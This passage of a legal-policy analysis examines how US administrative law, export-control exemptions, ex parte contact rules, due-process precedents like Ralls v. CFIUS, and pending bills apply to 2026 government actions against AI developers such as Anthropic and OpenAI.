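This duty helped Anthropic against the Pentagon, which had to give Judge Lin its thin file on the designation. It would not have affected the model-review order, because the act covers agencies and not the president. It also would not have helped OpenAI when officials asked the company to limit GPT-5.6, because courts normally review only decisions with legal consequences.

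### The exemption for export controls

Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts nearly everything the Commerce Department does under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. Lutnick therefore did not have to publish a draft before he restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or defend the order against a claim that it was arbitrary. The same exemption covered Nvidia's H20 licences in 2025, so anyone who suspected that the department had granted them for a bad reason had no ordinary way to challenge the decision in court.

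The main exception is for civil penalties, which require a hearing, so a developer could be sure of one only if it disobeyed an order and the department tried to fine it.

The exemption dates back at least to the Export Administration Act of 1979, which was the only major export-control statute to exempt the Commerce Department's actions from ordinary judicial review, according to the National Academies, which advise the government on science. But Congress also declared in that law that the public should be able to comment on new controls where practicable, as the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* shows. The matching section of the 2018 law contains no such statement. It does require the president to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations, but a letter to one company probably does not count as an amendment.

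There are good reasons for some exemption. If Commerce announced a chip ban months ahead, Chinese buyers would stockpile chips before it took effect. This reason is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because customers cannot stockpile it. They could use the time to copy some of its abilities through distillation, but that is slower and less complete than stockpiling chips.

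A company can still claim that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them, as Legion LegalTech did in June. Such claims rarely succeed when Congress has ruled out ordinary judicial review, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared one to a "Hail Mary pass". Outsiders can also request records under the Freedom of Information Act, which the exemption does not cover, but another section of the 2018 law keeps most licensing information confidential.

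A company can also bring constitutional claims, arguing that officials punished its speech, denied it a fair procedure or singled it out. The last argument is the most relevant to regulatory consistency, but it is weak in practice. The Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that a single person can sue over unequal treatment, but the government wins if it had any rational ground for the difference. Officials thought GPT-5.5 was less dangerous than Fable 5, which would probably count as a rational ground.

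### What officials may hear in private

The leading case on private lobbying of regulators is the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), about a 1979 rule on pollution from new coal-fired power plants. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, said the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been ready to set a strict limit of 0.55 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. Then a draft leaked, and the coal industry began what the group called an "ex parte blitz" (*ex parte* contacts are conversations with a decision-maker that other interested parties cannot hear). The EPA received almost 300 written submissions after the public comment period closed. Officials also held nine disputed meetings, two of them with coal industry representatives and the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd of West Virginia. The agency set the limit at 1.2 pounds.

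The court found all of this lawful. Congress had not banned private meetings in informal rulemaking, and the judges thought unelected officials should listen to the people they regulate. A coal executive could therefore change an official's mind in private, but the Clean Air Act still required the EPA to justify its rule with information in its public file, which everyone could see and answer.

One of the nine meetings was a White House briefing for President Carter that the agency never entered in the file. The court held that the agency did not have to enter it, because a president needs to supervise the executive branch and the agency had not relied on any information from the briefing. The court conceded that "undisclosed Presidential prodding" could lead an agency to choose a rule that the evidence supported but that it would not otherwise have chosen. Such prodding meets the definition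 of influence given at the start, and the court accepted that judges could not police it.

The court suggested a stricter approach when officials decide the rights of particular parties. In such cases, it said, the president has "no inherent executive power to control the rights of individuals", and fairness may require a record of his conversations. It also contrasted general policymaking with contests over "conflicting private claims to a valuable privilege", a phrase from a 1959 case about a television channel. The head of a company that wanted the channel had taken every member of the Federal Communications Commission to lunch and given each of them turkeys, and the court threw out the commission's decision.

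An export order against one developer, or a licence for one company's chips, is more like the award of a television channel than a pollution rule. But a court would have little law to apply. The Administrative Procedure Act bans private contacts only in formal, trial-like proceedings, as Siciliano (2014) notes in *Comments on Draft Ex Parte Recommendation*. Export decisions are exempt even from those provisions. The president's talks with David Sacks about the review order were even further from any ban, because the order was general policy and no agency was making a rule.

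*Costle* also discussed an older case in which a congressman had threatened to withhold money for Washington's subway unless the transportation secretary approved a bridge. The court held that the approval would be invalid if it rested even partly on that threat, because subway funding was irrelevant to whether the bridge met the legal standards. A challenger could make the same objection to a chip licence that depended on a 15% payment, but would first have to overcome the export exemption.

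Congress could require officials to record private contacts without banning them. The Administrative Conference (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed disclosure of such contacts in a recommendation as early as 1977, according to its *Draft Ex Parte Outline* (2013). Congress could go further and require a short public summary whenever an outsider urges officials to restrict or exempt a named company. Morrison argues in *Presidential Intervention in Informal Rulemaking* that the Constitution places few if any limits on Congress's power to restrict the president's part in rulemaking. The *Costle* judges were more cautious, and the present Supreme Court would probably be more protective of the president than Morrison was.

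A log would have shown what Sacks asked for in May, and whether Musk and Zuckerberg phoned before or after Trump cancelled the signing. But it could discourage useful warnings. Amazon might have hesitated to tell the Treasury secretary about the bypass if Anthropic, its business partner, would read a summary the next day. Publishing the summary a few weeks later, without technical details, would reduce that problem.

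### What a company may be owed in a security case

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near a naval installation. CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investment, found a security threat and stopped construction. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

Ralls won on appeal in the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014). The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but that did not prevent a constitutional challenge to how he had reached it, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014). Judge Henderson, who later dissented in Anthropic's case, wrote the opinion. She held that before the president takes a company's property in this way, the government must:

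1. inform the company of the official action;
2. show it the unclassified evidence on which officials relied;
3. give it a chance to rebut that evidence.

A company can meet officials and still not get a fair hearing. Ralls had already met committee officials, given them a presentation and answered their questions. The court thought this was not enough, because nobody had told the company what concerns it needed to address. Anthropic was in a similar position on 12 June. Amodei spoke to senior officials, but the company says they gave him only verbal evidence of the bypass.

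*Ralls* does not require the government to disclose classified information or the president's thinking, and the court left open whether executive privilege might also protect some unclassified documents. Much of the important evidence about Fable 5 may have been classified, since the NSA helped assess the danger. The government could show such evidence to company staff with security clearances, but *Ralls* does not require it. Courts also let officials act first and hold the hearing afterwards in a real emergency.

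Anthropic's claim would also have been weaker than Ralls's in one respect, because Ralls owned property worth about $6 million, whereas courts have long held that nobody has a right to trade with foreign countries. But Lutnick's order also covered foreigners inside the United States and in practice cut off American customers, so Anthropic lost more than exports.

A lawsuit would not necessarily have ended when the government withdrew the order. Courts can still hear a case about a short-lived action if the same company may face it again, and under *Ralls*, anything under two years is normally too short to litigate fully. Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, which would have helped Anthropic argue that it might face them again. But a company that delays its own case can lose this exception, so Anthropic would have been safer suing while the order was in force.

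The table shows what each safeguard did, or could have done, in the earlier cases.

| Decision | Could a court review the reasons under ordinary rules? | What a log of private contacts would have added | What a *Ralls* procedure would have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Yes | Little, because the lawsuit revealed the main negotiations | Notice and evidence before the designation |
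| Model-review order | No | Who phoned the president, when, and what they wanted | Nothing, because no company lost a right |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | What Amazon and at least five other companies told officials | Amazon's findings in writing, and time to answer them |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | No, because officials only made a request | Any objections officials made to particular customers | Probably nothing, because OpenAI agreed |
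| Nvidia's chip licences | No | What Huang and Trump offered each other | Nothing, because officials gave Nvidia what it wanted |

The right to a hearing protects companies that officials treat harshly, but it does nothing about favours, because the company that benefits has no reason to complain and its rivals usually have no legal right at stake. To guard against favours, it would be more useful for officials to log their contacts with companies and publish the reasons for their decisions.

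### The defence bill

By July 2026, Congress's defence bill for the next fiscal year included language that would bar the Pentagon from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. A related amendment proposed by George Whitesides, a California Democrat, appeared in a June list from the House Armed Services Committee (2026). It would require the Pentagon to notify a domestic supplier that holds a facility security clearance, as Anthropic did, when it acts on a supply-chain risk, to let the supplier respond, and to report more to Congress.

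The ban would have removed the Pentagon's most obvious reason for designating Anthropic, though officials could still have stopped buying Claude. But Hegseth used two statutes, and a ban that applied to only one would leave him the other. A future secretary could also cite the model's behaviour and leave the contract out of the memorandum, since the D.C. Circuit majority relied partly on the refusals that Anthropic builds into Claude. Whitesides's proposal would make that harder, because the supplier could answer the technical claim.

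The Pentagon has a reasonable objection to the ban. A supplier's insistence on a contract term may be evidence that its product will fail in an operation, and a broad ban could stop officials from considering that insistence. Congress could let officials consider it if they also had technical evidence of the danger.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on 8 December. The ban will protect companies only if both chambers pass a version that includes it, and Congress often drops contested provisions in final negotiations, as it did with the GAIN AI Act in 2025.

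### Remote access and testing before release

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, and the bill was still pending at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown. It would settle one of the main legal doubts about the June order in the government's favour. Because the bill would add to a law that is already exempt from ordinary review, the department would gain a clearer power without any new duty to explain how it used that power. Lawmakers could add such a duty to the bill.

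Other proposals would require testing before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. Under such a law, officials would have had to assess Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 under the same programme, instead of stopping one after its launch and asking the other's developer for voluntary cooperation. No test finds every flaw, so officials would still need a procedure for bypasses discovered later. Mandatory testing would also give officials power over every advanced model, including those of companies they dislike.

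The transparent statutory process that Anthropic wants for all developers could be quick. Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately, but have the suspension lapse after 14 days unless they gave written reasons and showed the developer their unclassified evidence. Under that rule, the June order's deadline would have been 26 June, the day Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic might not have got its models back much sooner, but other developers would have learned what officials considered dangerous.

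### Published thresholds instead of private letters

The Commerce Department could make some improvements without Congress. Just Security suggested that the department publish guidance on the danger it saw in Anthropic's models, how to remove it, and whether other models might share the weakness. This would have been the easiest remedy in June. Private letters to chip companies have often led to public restrictions, so publishing after an emergency would not be a radical change.

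The published control that Mayer Brown suggested would use 0Y521, a temporary classification for technology that the government wants to control but has not yet placed on its permanent list. Commerce used it in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images, and required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It published the rule, applied it to every seller, and took comments after the rule took effect. Officials can therefore act fast through a public rule, without writing privately to one company.

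Choosing the threshold is the difficult part for AI models. Suppose Commerce had controlled any model that scored above 83% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. Both Mythos 5, at 83.8%, and OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, at 85.6%, would have needed licences in June. OpenAI could not then have expanded its foreign partnerships freely while Anthropic's were frozen. But a developer could game a single benchmark by aiming for 82.9%. Commerce could use several tests and keep some questions secret, but this would make the threshold harder for developers to predict.

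Companies would also lobby over where to put the threshold. A developer whose model falls just below the proposed threshold has a strong reason to call it scientifically sound, while one whose model falls just above would want it raised. The same problem affects legislation. Business groups already try to shape the defence bill, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees in October. Anthropic and its opponents have spent tens of millions of dollars on AI politics, so any statute on frontier models would partly reflect what they want.

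Rivals can object to a bill or a published rule, but keeping the law current is harder because models improve faster than Congress legislates. A threshold written into a statute could be out of date within a year, so Congress would probably have to let an agency set it. Companies with access to that agency would again have an advantage.
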